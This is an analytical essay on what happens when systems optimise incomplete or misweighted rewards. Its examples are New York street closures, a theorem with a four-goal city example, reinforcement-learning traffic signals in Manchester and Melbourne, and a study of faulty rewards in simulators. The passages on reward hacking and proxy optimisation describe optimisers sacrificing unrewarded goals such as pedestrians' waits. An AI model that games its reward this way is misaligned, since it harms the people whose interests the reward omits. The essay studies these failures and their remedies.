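The case for counting other goals is that applicants have information that the model leaves out. A school without a playground, for example, can only use a street close to its building. PS 102 in East Harlem closes East 113th Street between Second Avenue and a dead end. This stretch is close to ideal for a playground because it has no through traffic, but the model treats such a closure as invalid because there is no other route to the far end. Schools also often stand on east-west side streets, and almost all of the model's lowest-rated segments run east to west. At least 28 of Manhattan's 69 listings for 2026 are on numbered cross streets. A programme that served schools well could therefore score badly on traffic.

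To find out which explanation is right, researchers could compare each programme street with streets the city might have chosen instead, such as those in rejected applications or nearby streets with similar simulated scores. They should compare pedestrian counts, the number of restaurants, and the number of children without a playground, all measured before the street was closed to cars, because the closure itself attracts people. If the programme's streets were no higher than the alternatives on any of these measures, the city probably chose poorly. If they were clearly higher, the city was getting something in return for the extra traffic.

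Both explanations could be partly right. Suppose a programme street has 2,000 walkers a day and a simulated score of −1, while a street two blocks away has just as many walkers and a score of 0.5. The city may have chosen the first street for its walkers, but choosing the second would have served just as many with less traffic.

The existing studies cannot settle this. Joseph and colleagues found evidence that closures can bring in customers, a benefit the score leaves out. But all three streets they studied were already in the programme, so the results don't show whether randomly chosen streets would have gained less.

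Another possible explanation is the age of the traffic data, which end in 2015. When the city began closing streets in 2020, the pandemic had emptied many of them. A closure that would have caused jams in 2014 might have barely delayed drivers in the spring of 2020. Traffic changed again in January 2025, when New York began charging vehicles to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street. In the first year 27 million fewer vehicles entered, a fall of 11%.

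If traffic fell equally on every street, the ranking would barely change, because the reward divides total traffic by its level on a random day. A fall concentrated south of 60th Street could change the ranking. Many of the programme's streets are there, in neighbourhoods such as Greenwich Village and Chinatown, and closing them today would probably divert fewer cars than the simulation assumes. Researchers could measure the effect on the ranking by rerunning the model with current traffic, though they would need a substitute for the taxi records, such as mobile phone data.

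## When leaving out a goal does harm: a theorem and a worked city example

Nobody has measured whether pedestrians would gain or lose from the streets that the Manhattan model selects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally when optimising an incomplete reward must eventually cause harm, and their theorems hold for any optimisation algorithm.

### A city with four goals

In their model, people value L attributes of the world, and a state of the world is a list of scores, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute. The true objective, U(s), rises whenever one score rises and the others stay the same. The designers can include only J < L of the attributes in the reward. The reward does not depend on the others, which are called the unmentioned attributes.

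All the attributes draw on one limited resource. A cost function, C(s), increases with every score, and a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. Each attribute also has a minimum value, bᵢ.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers value ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. The total value is the sum of the four goals' scores, whose squares can add up to at most 100.

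The same arithmetic works for a city that values car flow, collision safety, pedestrian use and local trade, each with a floor of zero. The shared resource stands for street space, green time at signals and money. Because the limit applies to the squares of the scores, each further point uses more of the resource than the last. Raising a score from 3 to 4 uses 7 units, and raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13.

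Suppose the city starts with 3 for car flow, 3 for safety, 5 for pedestrian use and 5 for trade. The squares of these values add up to 68, which leaves 32 units spare. The reward is car flow plus safety. The table shows a system that uses the spare capacity before it reduces pedestrian use or trade.

| Stage | Car flow | Safety | Pedestrian use | Local trade | Rewarded score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
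| Start | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| Spare capacity used up | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimisation | 6 | 6 | 3.74 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| Nearly finished | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The rewarded score rises throughout. Total value rises from 16 to its maximum of 20, then falls to 14.14, below where it started. The exchange is worst in the last stage, when the system gains 0.14 points of reward by giving up the remaining two points of pedestrian use and trade.

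The early improvement depends on the path the four scores take. If the system instead moved them all in a straight line from start to end, the reward would still rise throughout and the city would end with the same scores, but total value would fall from the first step. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a similar point about language models: under an imperfect reward, true value can rise throughout, peak and then fall, or fall immediately.

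### Why the unmentioned goals end at their minimum

Theorem 1 in the paper applies to any reward that is continuous and increases with each attribute it includes. If optimisation converges to a final state s*, every attribute k left out of the reward is at its lower bound in that state (s*ₖ = bₖ).

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system has settled at s*, but some unmentioned attribute k is still above its floor.

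1. Lower attribute k by a small amount ε. This frees some of the resource, because C increases with every score. The reward stays the same, because it does not depend on k.
2. Spend the freed resource on an attribute j that the reward does include, raising it by a small amount δ. Since C is continuous, some δ is small enough to keep C(s) ≤ 0.
3. The new state is possible and has a higher reward than s*. So s* was not the best state for the reward, and the system had not finished.

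For this reason, the state (7, 7, 1, 1) is not final in the city example. Cutting pedestrian use from 1 to 0.5 frees 0.75 units of the resource, enough to raise car flow from 7 to about 7.05. The reward goes up by 0.05 and total value goes down by 0.45.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the theorem alone does not show that the final state is bad. If the city had started at (3, 3, 2, 2), with a total of 10, the same optimisation would have eliminated pedestrian use and trade and still raised the total to 14.14.

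### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the damage can be arbitrarily large. The condition is that, for every number u, the set of states that the resource allows and that people value at u or more is compact. Here, compact means that the set includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity. States far enough away in any direction are therefore either impossible or worth less than u.

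The theorem's condition is both necessary and sufficient for the following result. For every value u, every incomplete reward of the kind in Theorem 1 and every attribute that reward leaves out, complete optimisation eventually brings the true objective down to u or below if that attribute's floor is low enough.

The sum-of-squares example can't show this, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as meeting the theorem's conditions. A score of −3 uses as much of the resource as a score of 3, so the system would stop at zero however low the floor was. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026), a philosopher's study of the same model, gives a better example with two attributes, x and y, and a limit of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Let x be car flow and y pedestrian use, with the reward equal to x and the total value equal to x + y.

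| Floor for pedestrian use | Final car flow | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Lowering the floor from 0 to −10 gives drivers 0.07 more points and walkers 10 fewer. The system still lowers it because the reward includes only the drivers' points.

Compactness fails when an exchange remains worthwhile no matter how many times it is repeated. Suppose a city can always trade one point of car flow for one point of pedestrian use, and values pedestrian use twice as highly. A system rewarded only for pedestrian use would then give up car flow without limit, and the total value to the city would keep rising.

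Neth objects that the condition is too weak to predict harm, because the outcome also depends on the floor. Neth also argues that it is too strong, because it rules out any true objective with a worst possible value, and an incomplete reward can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance. It requires that at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor today and matters so much that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. By Theorem 1, complete optimisation pushes every unmentioned attribute to its floor, so if Actual Balance holds, it must leave people worse off than doing nothing.

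This is closer to what a city needs to know, but it is stricter than necessary. The example city could lose all pedestrian use and still raise its total from 16 to 17.3 by dividing the resource equally among the other three goals. The same is true if it loses only trade, so Actual Balance fails. Yet optimising only car flow and safety lowers the total to 14.14, because it removes both pedestrian use and trade. A city with several omitted goals should therefore ask what would happen if it lost all of them at once.

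### Including every goal with the wrong weights

Putting all four goals into the reward is not always enough, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They study rewards that increase with every attribute people value but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. If the set of possible states is bounded, such a reward can lead to any non-dominated state, meaning one where no goal can improve unless another gets worse.

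In the city, one such state has 10 for car flow and zero for every other goal. Its total of 10 is lower than the 14.14 that results from omitting two goals. A simple weighted sum can produce a state close to this one. If car flow has ten times the weight of each other goal, the system ends with about 9.9 for car flow and 1 for each of the rest, a total of 12.8.

Cross and colleagues prove only that bad weights exist, not that designers are likely to choose them. In this example, moderate errors in the weights do much less damage. Giving pedestrian use and trade half the weight of the other two goals leads to about 6.3 each for car flow and safety and 3.2 each for pedestrian use and trade, a total of about 19 out of a possible 20.

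A model in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) gives the same numbers. In it, a system divides limited effort among several goals, guided partly by the score its designers measure and partly by what they actually want. Wang and Huang conclude that the unmeasured goals generally get too little effort, though not necessarily none. If the measured score and the true goals have equal influence, the example city again reaches about 19.

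A street-planning system trained only on traffic and collisions has no such second influence, so the harsher result of Theorem 1 applies. A transport department that combines a traffic score with its own judgement, as Witter and Rosenblatt recommend, is closer to Wang and Huang's case.

### How far the theorem reaches a real street plan

Theorem 1 assumes that a system can always take a little from one goal and give it to another, and that it keeps doing so until no such exchange remains. Choosing streets to close is much more limited, because a planner can only close a whole road segment or leave it open, and there may be no closure that gives up a little pedestrian use for slightly faster traffic. New York's programme covered under 1% of Manhattan's segments, so even the worst choice of streets could not bring pedestrian use across the island to its minimum.

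A limited choice can still do harm, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it. If the closures that most help traffic also push cars onto busy walking streets, pedestrians will be worse off.

The outcome also depends on floors, the levels below which a goal cannot fall. Most streets that stay open to cars keep their sidewalks, for example, and a city can set a minimum crossing time at signals. In the four-goal example, any floor above 1 for both pedestrian use and trade leaves the city better off than it was at the start. With a floor of 3, the final total is 18.8.

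The assumption that goals compete is the hardest to judge. Economists distinguish tasks that are substitutes, where effort on one makes the other harder, from complements, where it makes the other easier. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) reviews this distinction in connection with incomplete rewards. Green time for cars and green time for people crossing their path are clear substitutes, but closing part of Broadway in 2009 seems to have advanced several goals at once.

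### Times Square in 2009

The main evidence on the Times Square and Herald Square project, which began in May 2009, is the New York City Department of Transportation's *Green Light for Midtown Evaluation Report* (2010). The injury figures below compare June to November 2009 with the average for the same months in the three previous years.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers and passengers injured | 27 | 10 |
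| Pedestrians injured | 37 | 24 |
| Cyclists injured | 11 | 12 |
| Pedestrians per hour at peak times, Times Square | 20,219 | 22,381 |
| People walking in the roadway, one block of Seventh Avenue | 5,025 | 1,022 |
| People sitting or standing in Times Square at a given moment | 17 | 90 |

A city survey also found substantially less traffic pollution in Times Square than a year earlier, and less than elsewhere in Midtown, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Pedestrians, Including Bill Clinton, Breathe Easier in the New Times Square* (2011). The evidence on local trade is weak. Of the New Yorkers surveyed in Times Square, 42% said they shopped in the area more often.

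The effect on traffic was mixed. The recession had sped up traffic everywhere, so the New York City Department of Transportation compared 1.13 million taxi trips in West Midtown, where the closures were, with 890,000 in East Midtown as a control.

| Direction of trip | Change in speed, West Midtown | Change in speed, East Midtown |
|---|---|---|
| North | +17% | +8% |
| South | −2% | +3% |
| East | +5% | +2% |
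| West | +9% | +7% |
| All trips | +7% | +5% |

Travel improved for northbound drivers but worsened for southbound drivers, and the overall advantage over East Midtown was two percentage points. Timed test drives gave less favourable results. Crosstown trips took 13% longer, though this varied widely between streets, and the department had concentrated on streets where it expected the most disruption. The 15% improvement that Witter and Rosenblatt cite matches the department's result for Sixth Avenue alone. Travel times improved by 4% on Seventh Avenue and worsened by 6% on Eighth Avenue.

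The injury figures are small and have no control area for comparison, so the recession may explain part of the fall. Even so, the project gave pedestrians far more space and made them safer, and it left drivers little or no worse off overall. Mayor Michael Bloomberg made the closures permanent in February 2010 (Grossmann, 2010, *Times Square Will Remain a Pedestrian Mall*).

These results are consistent with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which every goal can improve as long as there is spare capacity. Midtown had some. Broadway cuts diagonally across the street grid, so it added a third road to intersections that already had two, and each road needed its own green light. Removing Broadway from these intersections shortened the crosswalks and gave Seventh Avenue 8% more green time at Times Square and Sixth Avenue 66% more at Herald Square. The project also included dozens of other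 changes to signals, lanes and parking, so the results can't be attributed to the closures alone.

Nagurney (2010) describes the closure as the reverse of Braess's paradox. In the paradox, a new road makes every journey slower because each driver picks the route quickest for them, and together they overload part of the network. Closing such a road can make every journey faster.

Few streets are likely to benefit from closure as much as Broadway did. Before the project, Broadway's intersection at Times Square had 137% more pedestrian crashes than other avenues in the area. A system that starts with the most beneficial closures will use up places like this early. Later closures are more likely to involve a trade-off between drivers and pedestrians, so results from the first few are a poor guide to what later ones will do.

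### Keeping the unmentioned goals fixed

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to forbid the system from changing any attribute the reward leaves out. The reward is then the true objective with those attributes fixed at their starting values, and Proposition 2 shows that every gain in reward is an equal gain in total value. The example city would go from (3, 3, 5, 5) to (5, 5, 5, 5) and stop there, because raising the reward further would require making things worse for walkers or shops.

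The rule reached the best possible total only because pedestrian use and trade happened to start at their ideal levels. From (3, 3, 2, 2), the same rule leads to about (6.8, 6.8, 2, 2). The total rises from 10 to 17.6, but pedestrian use and trade stay at 2.

To apply the rule, a city would need the same forecasts of pedestrian use that it would need to include pedestrians in the reward. Taken literally, the rule would also have blocked the Times Square plazas, because they increased the number of pedestrians by 11%. A rule against reducing pedestrian use would make more sense than a rule against changing it.

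### Revising the reward at intervals

The other remedy, letting people stop the system or give it a new reward at regular intervals, is not enough on its own. If a system destroys a large amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in reward, as in Proposition 3, the safest response is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient system, which reduces an unmentioned attribute only when it needs the freed resource to raise the reward. Unlike the straight-line route, the route in the table above is efficient.

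The choice of attributes for the reward depends on their sensitivity, which is how much total value one more unit of the resource would add if the city spent it on that attribute:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

In the city example, sensitivity equals 1 / (2sᵢ), so the goals with the lowest scores have the highest sensitivity. At the start, car flow and safety each have a sensitivity of 0.17, while pedestrian use and trade each have 0.10, so a reward for car flow and safety is the right one to begin with.

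According to Theorem 3, an efficient system that raises the reward will also raise total value if the reward includes the J most sensitive attributes and the system stays close enough to the starting state. Proposition 4 extends this to repeated revisions of the reward. If the system changes the world slowly enough between revisions, total value is guaranteed to keep rising until the most sensitive attributes inside and outside the reward are equally sensitive.

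In the example, that happens at (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are 0.10. If the council reviewed the plan late and found the city at (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74), pedestrian use and trade would each have a sensitivity of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the other two goals. The council should then reward pedestrian use and trade instead.

Proposition 5 combines the remedies. At each review, the reward includes only the most sensitive and the least sensitive attribute, and the system keeps everything else fixed. If U and C also meet some standard conditions on their shape, this process leads to the best possible state. Starting from (7, 7, 1, 1), the city could first give up some car flow for more pedestrian use, reaching (5, 7, 5, 1) and a total of 18, and then give up some safety for more local trade, reaching (5, 5, 5, 5) and a total of 20.

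Neth objects that anyone who could measure every attribute and its sensitivity would not need an incomplete reward. The objection is weaker for street closures than for most problems. Counting walkers on every segment in Manhattan before training a system would be very expensive, but counting them on ten newly closed segments and the streets around them is manageable. A city could close a few streets, count the walkers, revise the reward and continue. It would need a firm rule that no more streets close until the counts are in. It would also need to use removable barriers, because a street rebuilt in concrete would be much harder to change back if the results were bad.

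Neth suggests optimising the best reward available and stopping when things start to get worse. This is less demanding because people need to know only whether total value is rising or falling. Even that can be difficult to judge, because effects may be delayed and changes may have other causes. For example, a shop might take a year to close after losing its customers.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a further reason to stop early. They show that for very capable systems, under certain conditions, unlimited optimisation of an imperfect reward ends in catastrophe, while limited optimisation can improve on the starting point. They limit optimisation by penalising the system for moving away from a baseline policy. They prove that a suitable limit exists but do not show how to find it. In the example city, the council should stop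 when the rewarded score reaches 10, but it could not identify that point from the score alone, because the score keeps rising smoothly to 14.14.

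## An intersection in Greater Manchester: thirty rewards for cars and pedestrians

A trained system can perform badly on a goal even when its reward includes that goal. In *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control*, Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton (2020) trained signal controllers for a simulated intersection in Greater Manchester using thirty different rewards, all of which counted both vehicles and pedestrians. One reward that weighted the two equally produced the shortest vehicle waits of the thirty at normal traffic levels, but left pedestrians waiting 14 minutes on average.

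Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton found only two previous studies that had included pedestrians in this sort of optimisation, and only one of those used reinforcement learning, with a single reward. Cabrejas Egea worked for Vivacity Labs, the company whose sensors supplied the data.

### Four stages, one of them for pedestrians

The intersection has four arms, six incoming lanes and four pedestrian crossings. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton set the simulated traffic levels and turning movements using 3.5 months of data from camera sensors at the real site. The signals move between stages, each a set of green lights that can safely be on together.

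| Stage | Who has a green light |
|---|---|
| 1 | Traffic turning right from the north, as a step towards stage 2 |
| 2 | North-south traffic |
| 3 | Pedestrians on all four crossings, while every vehicle has a red light |
| 4 | East-west traffic |

The learning system can request stage 2, 3 or 4. Once a stage has run for its minimum time, the system decides every 0.6 seconds whether to extend it or switch to another. It never has to choose stage 3, and it can extend a green light for cars indefinitely. Its input is the past 12 seconds of data on the current stage, how full each lane is and whether anyone has pressed a crossing button. The input does not include how many people are waiting or how long they have waited.

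Every reward is a weighted sum of a score for vehicles and a score for pedestrians:

R = a × R(vehicles) + b × R(pedestrians), where a + b = 1

The thirty rewards come from sixteen formulas, which use five kinds of measure: queue length, waiting time, delay, average speed and throughput (the number of vehicles and people that get through). Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton tried seven of the formulas with three values of b: 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. The pedestrian score counts four times as much as the vehicle score at 0.8, and 19 times as much at 0.95.

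For each reward, the researchers trained ten copies of the system, each on 1,500 simulated half-hours, and kept the copy that performed best against two conventional controllers. They then ran that copy 100 times at each of three traffic levels: normal (1,714 vehicles an hour), peak (2,117) and oversaturated (2,571, though the paper also gives this as 2,400). They compared all the systems by average waiting time, including those trained with rewards based on other measures.

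### Equal weights and a 14-minute wait

The table gives average waits in seconds for some of the rewards and for the two conventional controllers. A vehicle's delay is the time it has lost compared with driving at the maximum speed, and a pedestrian's delay is the time spent waiting.

| Reward or controller | Vehicles, normal traffic | Pedestrians, normal traffic | Vehicles, oversaturated | Pedestrians, oversaturated |
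|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, equal weights | 6.39 | 849.52 | 14.43 | 849.52 |
| Delay, 80% on pedestrians | 8.39 | 46.78 | 20.93 | 143.27 |
| Delay, 95% on pedestrians | 7.92 | 26.21 | 20.99 | 47.34 |
| Queue length | 7.87 | 16.47 | 19.80 | 17.94 |
| Average speed and number of pedestrians waiting | 7.86 | 14.79 | 24.84 | 15.56 |
| Vehicle-actuated controller | 10.62 | 38.36 | 38.10 | 56.32 |
| Longest queue first | 6.92 | 196.09 | 21.57 | 596.32 |

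An average wait of 849.52 seconds is close to the longest possible. Pedestrians who arrive at random times in a half-hour test and never get a green light wait an average of 900 seconds before the test ends. The average is also the same at every traffic level, as it would be if the same pedestrians arrived each time and none crossed. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton say that policies like this one served pedestrians "rarely, if ever".

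Drivers gained very little from this policy. Compared with the policy trained on the speed-based reward in the table, it saved each vehicle about a second and a half at normal traffic levels and delayed each pedestrian by almost 14 minutes more.

The speed-based reward also did much better for both cars and pedestrians than the vehicle-actuated controller, a type common in Britain. But that controller is a weak baseline, because it extends a green light by 1.5 seconds whenever it detects a vehicle, so the pedestrian stage has trouble starting in steady traffic. The other controller starts the pedestrian stage only when more pedestrians than vehicles are queuing at any sensor. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton acknowledge that both controllers, in their basic form, are poorly suited to intersections with pedestrians.

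### Why the policy leaves pedestrians waiting

The arithmetic doesn't support the explanation that the system disadvantaged pedestrians because doing so raised its reward, even though Stage 3 stops the traffic on all four arms and most intersections have many more cars than people on foot.

About 857 vehicles arrive in half an hour of normal traffic. Putting 95% of the weight on pedestrians makes each vehicle wait 1.53 seconds longer, or about 1,300 seconds in all, and saves each pedestrian about 823 seconds. The total wait is therefore lower with as few as two pedestrians in that half-hour, even if their time counts no more than drivers' time. The paper does not give the number of pedestrians, but an urban intersection with four crossings surely gets more than two. The delay reward also counts time lost to slow driving, so the break-even number of pedestrians may be a little higher. Even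 so, the policy with the 14-minute wait almost certainly scores badly on the reward it was trained on.

Here the reward penalised long waits for pedestrians, but training failed to find a policy that avoided them. This differs from the failure in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, where optimisation succeeds but the reward leaves out a goal.

Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton offer two explanations. First, delay, waiting time and throughput build up over time, while a queue or an average speed is measured at a single moment. Because the system can extend a stage any number of times, a delay-based reward for an action depends partly on how long the action lasted, which makes the action's value harder to learn. Second, the delay formula mixes two measures, because the sensors cannot track a pedestrian's speed. The second explanation seems weak, since the speed-based rewards also mix measures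 and work well, as Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton note.

The system's short horizon and limited information may also contribute to the problem. With the study's discount factor of 0.8, a reward ten decisions away counts for about a tenth of its size, and ten decisions take only six seconds while the system is extending a green light. Someone who has just pressed the button adds almost nothing to the penalty, and the discount means the long wait ahead of them barely counts. After ten minutes the penalty is large, but the network still receives the same signal that someone has pressed the button, so it can't treat the two cases differently.

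A maximum wait for pedestrians would prevent the worst outcome whatever the reward weights. The simulated signal controller already enforced minimum green times and safe changes between stages. It could also have started stage 3 within, say, 90 seconds of someone pressing the button. This would set a floor on pedestrians' share of green time, like the floors in the example city.

### When more weight means longer waits

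Designers usually try to fix a neglected goal by raising its weight in the reward. The table shows the average pedestrian wait in seconds, at normal traffic levels, for the seven formulas that Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton tested with different weights.

| Reward based on | 50% on pedestrians | 80% on pedestrians | 95% on pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | 41.05 | 28.80 | 19.00 |
| Waiting time, divided by estimated demand | 56.00 | 23.52 | 18.07 |
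| Change in waiting time | 82.57 | 33.35 | 42.36 |
| Delay | 849.52 | 46.78 | 26.21 |
| Delay, divided by estimated demand | 811.38 | 44.55 | 48.76 |
| Change in delay | 211.41 | 66.46 | 99.40 |
| Throughput | 23.60 | 51.96 | 101.07 |

Raising the pedestrian weight from 50% to 80% shortened pedestrian waits under six of the seven formulas, but raising it again to 95% lengthened them under four. Under the throughput formula, each increase made pedestrians wait longer. Drivers also waited longer at 80% (35.53 seconds on average) and 95% (26.28 seconds) than at 50% (18.71 seconds).

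Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton conclude that the right weights depend on the form of the reward as well as on the numbers of vehicles and pedestrians, but they don't explain how throughput produces this result. One possible reason is that the formula counts each person once, on crossing, whether they waited ten seconds or three minutes. As long as everyone crosses eventually, a higher weight adds little reward for letting them cross sooner.

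Chance in training may also have affected the results. The detailed results cover only one trained copy for each reward, so the published spreads measure how much waits vary between test runs of that copy, not how much they would vary if the system were trained again. Results for all ten copies would make it easier to tell whether a reward performed badly because of its formula or because of chance in training.

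In the four-goal city of the previous section, halving the weight on two goals reduced the total value only from 20 to about 19. That calculation assumed the optimiser always finds the state with the highest reward. At the Manchester intersection, where training could fail, lowering the pedestrian weight in the delay formula from 80% to 50% raised the average pedestrian wait from 47 seconds to 14 minutes.

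The weight in such a formula is therefore a poor guide to a city's priorities. A city may set b to 0.95 only because that setting happened to train an acceptable policy, not because it values a pedestrian's minute 19 times as highly as a driver's. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton add that weights tuned for one intersection would not carry over to another, which removes much of the advantage of a system that is supposed to learn by itself.

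### Rewards that need no tuning

Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton recommend the speed-based rewards, in which the vehicle score is the average speed divided by the maximum speed. In the version shown above, the pedestrian score depends on the number of people waiting divided by the largest number the designers consider acceptable, capped at 1. Both scores therefore run from 0 to 1, so a large number of cars can't outweigh a small number of pedestrians by number alone.

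The reward based on queue length did almost as well without any tuning. Each queued vehicle or pedestrian counts as one. Adding up queue length over time gives the total time everyone spends queuing, so this reward penalises much the same thing as the waiting-time reward with equal weights. Vehicle waits under the two were almost identical, at 7.87 and 7.80 seconds, but pedestrians waited 16 seconds under the queue reward and 41 under the waiting-time reward. This is good evidence that two rewards can encode nearly the same priorities and still produce very different policies, because one is easier to learn from.

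The speed-based rewards still contain a choice of priorities. If the acceptable number of waiting pedestrians is ten, one more person at the kerb counts as much as a drop in average speed of 10% of the maximum. If it is five, the equivalent drop is 20% of the maximum. A city using these rewards would have to choose this number, and the paper doesn't state which one it used.

The preprint also contains some apparent errors. One is in the equations for the speed-based rewards, which add the pedestrian term instead of subtracting it, so as printed the reward rises when more people wait. A system trained that way would have kept pedestrians waiting, but these systems produced some of the shortest pedestrian waits in the study, so the code almost certainly has the right sign.

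More importantly, the paper reports the wrong oversaturated-traffic figures for the speed-based reward that uses pedestrian waiting time. The values given, 10.62 and 38.36 seconds, are the vehicle-actuated controller's figures for normal traffic, copied along with their spreads. The real result is therefore missing, although the paper concludes that speed-based rewards do best across all traffic levels. Of the other three speed-based rewards, only one beat the queue reward for both vehicles and pedestrians in oversaturated traffic.

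### Results from real streets

After the experiments, some of the trained systems controlled real traffic at the intersection. *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (2020), a companion study that left out pedestrians, also reports that its system later controlled real traffic. Later field results are mostly about vehicles, and none clearly comes from this intersection.

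The company, now called VivaCity, reported that its system cut the average journey time through one Manchester intersection from 55 seconds to 43 (VivaCity, 2022). The figures cover 103,525 journeys under the old system and 57,660 under the new one.

A trial in Salford compared the company's system with SCOOT, an adaptive system that British cities have used for decades. According to UKTIN's *Smart Junctions 5G* (2023), journey times fell by 13% across two neighbouring intersections and by 5% to 6% at a signal-controlled pedestrian crossing on a main road through a university campus.

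That trial measured journey times by matching number plates, so its results don't include how long pedestrians waited, which is a serious gap at a pedestrian crossing. We can't tell from the published figures whether cars saved time there because the new system wasted less green time or because students waited longer to cross.

The company knew about the gap. Its first product, due in early 2022, focused on congestion, according to *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals* in Highways News. In *Vivacity’s Smart Junctions Journey for Traffic Signals* in Future Transport News, the company wrote that vehicle delay would remain its main measure, but it would later add stopped time for pedestrians and cyclists.

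A later trial in Cambridge compared the system with a newly recalibrated version of MOVA, another established British system. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local public programme, reports similar journey times for motor traffic and "significant benefits for active travel", but gives no figures for the benefits. VivaCity's published list of findings from the external evaluation covers the accuracy and detail of its sensor data, but not pedestrian waits.

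Trials elsewhere have helped pedestrians with simple rules that don't depend on finding the right weight for pedestrians in a reward. In 2021, TfL, London's transport authority, equipped 18 crossings with signals that stay green for pedestrians until a vehicle approaches. It found that pedestrians had quicker journeys and obeyed red lights more often, with almost no effect on traffic. In Sydney, thermal cameras detect crowds leaving ferries and buses, and the signals give them longer or more frequent green lights. NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer* reports that 34% fewer people stepped out while the red signal was flashing.

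### Counting people instead of vehicles

Researchers still rarely include pedestrians in the reward. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* reviewed 44 recent studies of reinforcement learning for groups of traffic signals and found only two that did. Its own reward gives every delayed person equal weight.

The researchers tested their system on a simulated corridor of three intersections in Melbourne, in six scenarios with pedestrians and one without. In all seven, it produced less total delay across all travellers than any of the nine methods they compared it with. But in each of the six scenarios with pedestrians, at least one other method gave pedestrians a shorter average wait. Off-peak, for example, the new system delayed each vehicle by 98 seconds and each pedestrian by 77, while another method, CMRM, delayed each vehicle by 156 seconds and each pedestrian by 46. The researchers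 suggest that their system favoured vehicles because far more people were travelling in them than on foot.

One of its experiments shows that the same reward can affect the two groups differently. The researchers trained the system with and without "action branching", which makes learning more effective by splitting a large decision about all three intersections into several smaller ones. The table gives average delays in seconds.

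| Scenario | Vehicles, without branching | Vehicles, with branching | Pedestrians, without branching | Pedestrians, with branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-peak | 130 | 98 | 51 | 77 |
| Rush hour | 281 | 134 | 55 | 72 |
| Start of the school day | 234 | 111 | 60 | 78 |

The technique reduced total delay by 16%, 30% and 47% in the three scenarios, but pedestrians waited longer in all three. Under this reward, that is an improvement, because the many travellers in vehicles saved more time in total than the smaller number of pedestrians lost. Counting everyone equally does not make waits equal, because the larger group's time dominates the total. A city that wants short waits for both groups needs to include that goal in the reward.

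Pedestrian waits in Melbourne also depended heavily on the training settings. When the researchers tried discount factors from 0.95 to 0.99 with the same reward, the average pedestrian wait ranged from 77 to 120 seconds, while vehicle delay ranged only from 93 to 106. A city that tested only one trained system could easily misjudge how the reward affects pedestrians.

Counting people instead of vehicles can reduce the influence of pedestrians. Suppose eight pedestrians and six cars are waiting. The queue reward from Manchester counts each pedestrian and each car as one, so the pedestrians outweigh the cars by eight to six. If cars carry 1.5 people on average, a reward that counts people gives the cars a weight of nine and the pedestrians a weight of eight. Counting people therefore helps pedestrians when it replaces a reward that ignores them, but when it replaces one that already counts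 each pedestrian as equal to a car, it helps drivers, and bus passengers most of all.

Simulations like these usually assume that pedestrians wait for a green light however long it takes. In *Regulating jaywalking behaviour in adaptive traffic signal control*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead simulate a Melbourne intersection where people become more likely to cross on red as they lose patience and see a gap in the traffic. The reward penalises delay and the danger from such crossings. The trained system reduced pedestrian delay and jaywalking compared with a conventional actuated controller.

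On a real street, few people would wait 14 minutes at the kerb. Most would cross on red, which would improve a reward based only on queues or waiting times, because people who ran across between the cars would no longer be in the queue.

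## A highway merge and an epidemic: stronger optimisers on incomplete rewards

At the Manchester intersection, pedestrians waited 14 minutes under one reward because training had failed to find a policy that scored well on it. Pan and colleagues studied what happens when training succeeds but the reward is faulty. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulators, trained policies on each, and scored the policies on a true objective not used in training. They also varied the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000, to see whether stronger optimisation helped or hurt.

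| Simulator | True objective | Fault in the reward | Did larger networks lower the true score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway traffic | Short journeys, gentle driving | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Highway traffic | Same | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, suddenly |
| Highway traffic | Same | Average speed replaces journey time | Yes, suddenly |
| Highway traffic | Same | Counts speed only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
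| Epidemic | Health, economy and political cost | Too little weight on health | No |
| Epidemic | Same | Leaves out political cost | Yes, suddenly |
| River Raid, an Atari game | Points, with smooth flying | Too little weight on smooth flying | No |
| River Raid | Points | Rewards surviving without shooting | No |
| Insulin dosing | Low cost of treatment | Counts health risk, not cost | Yes, gradually |

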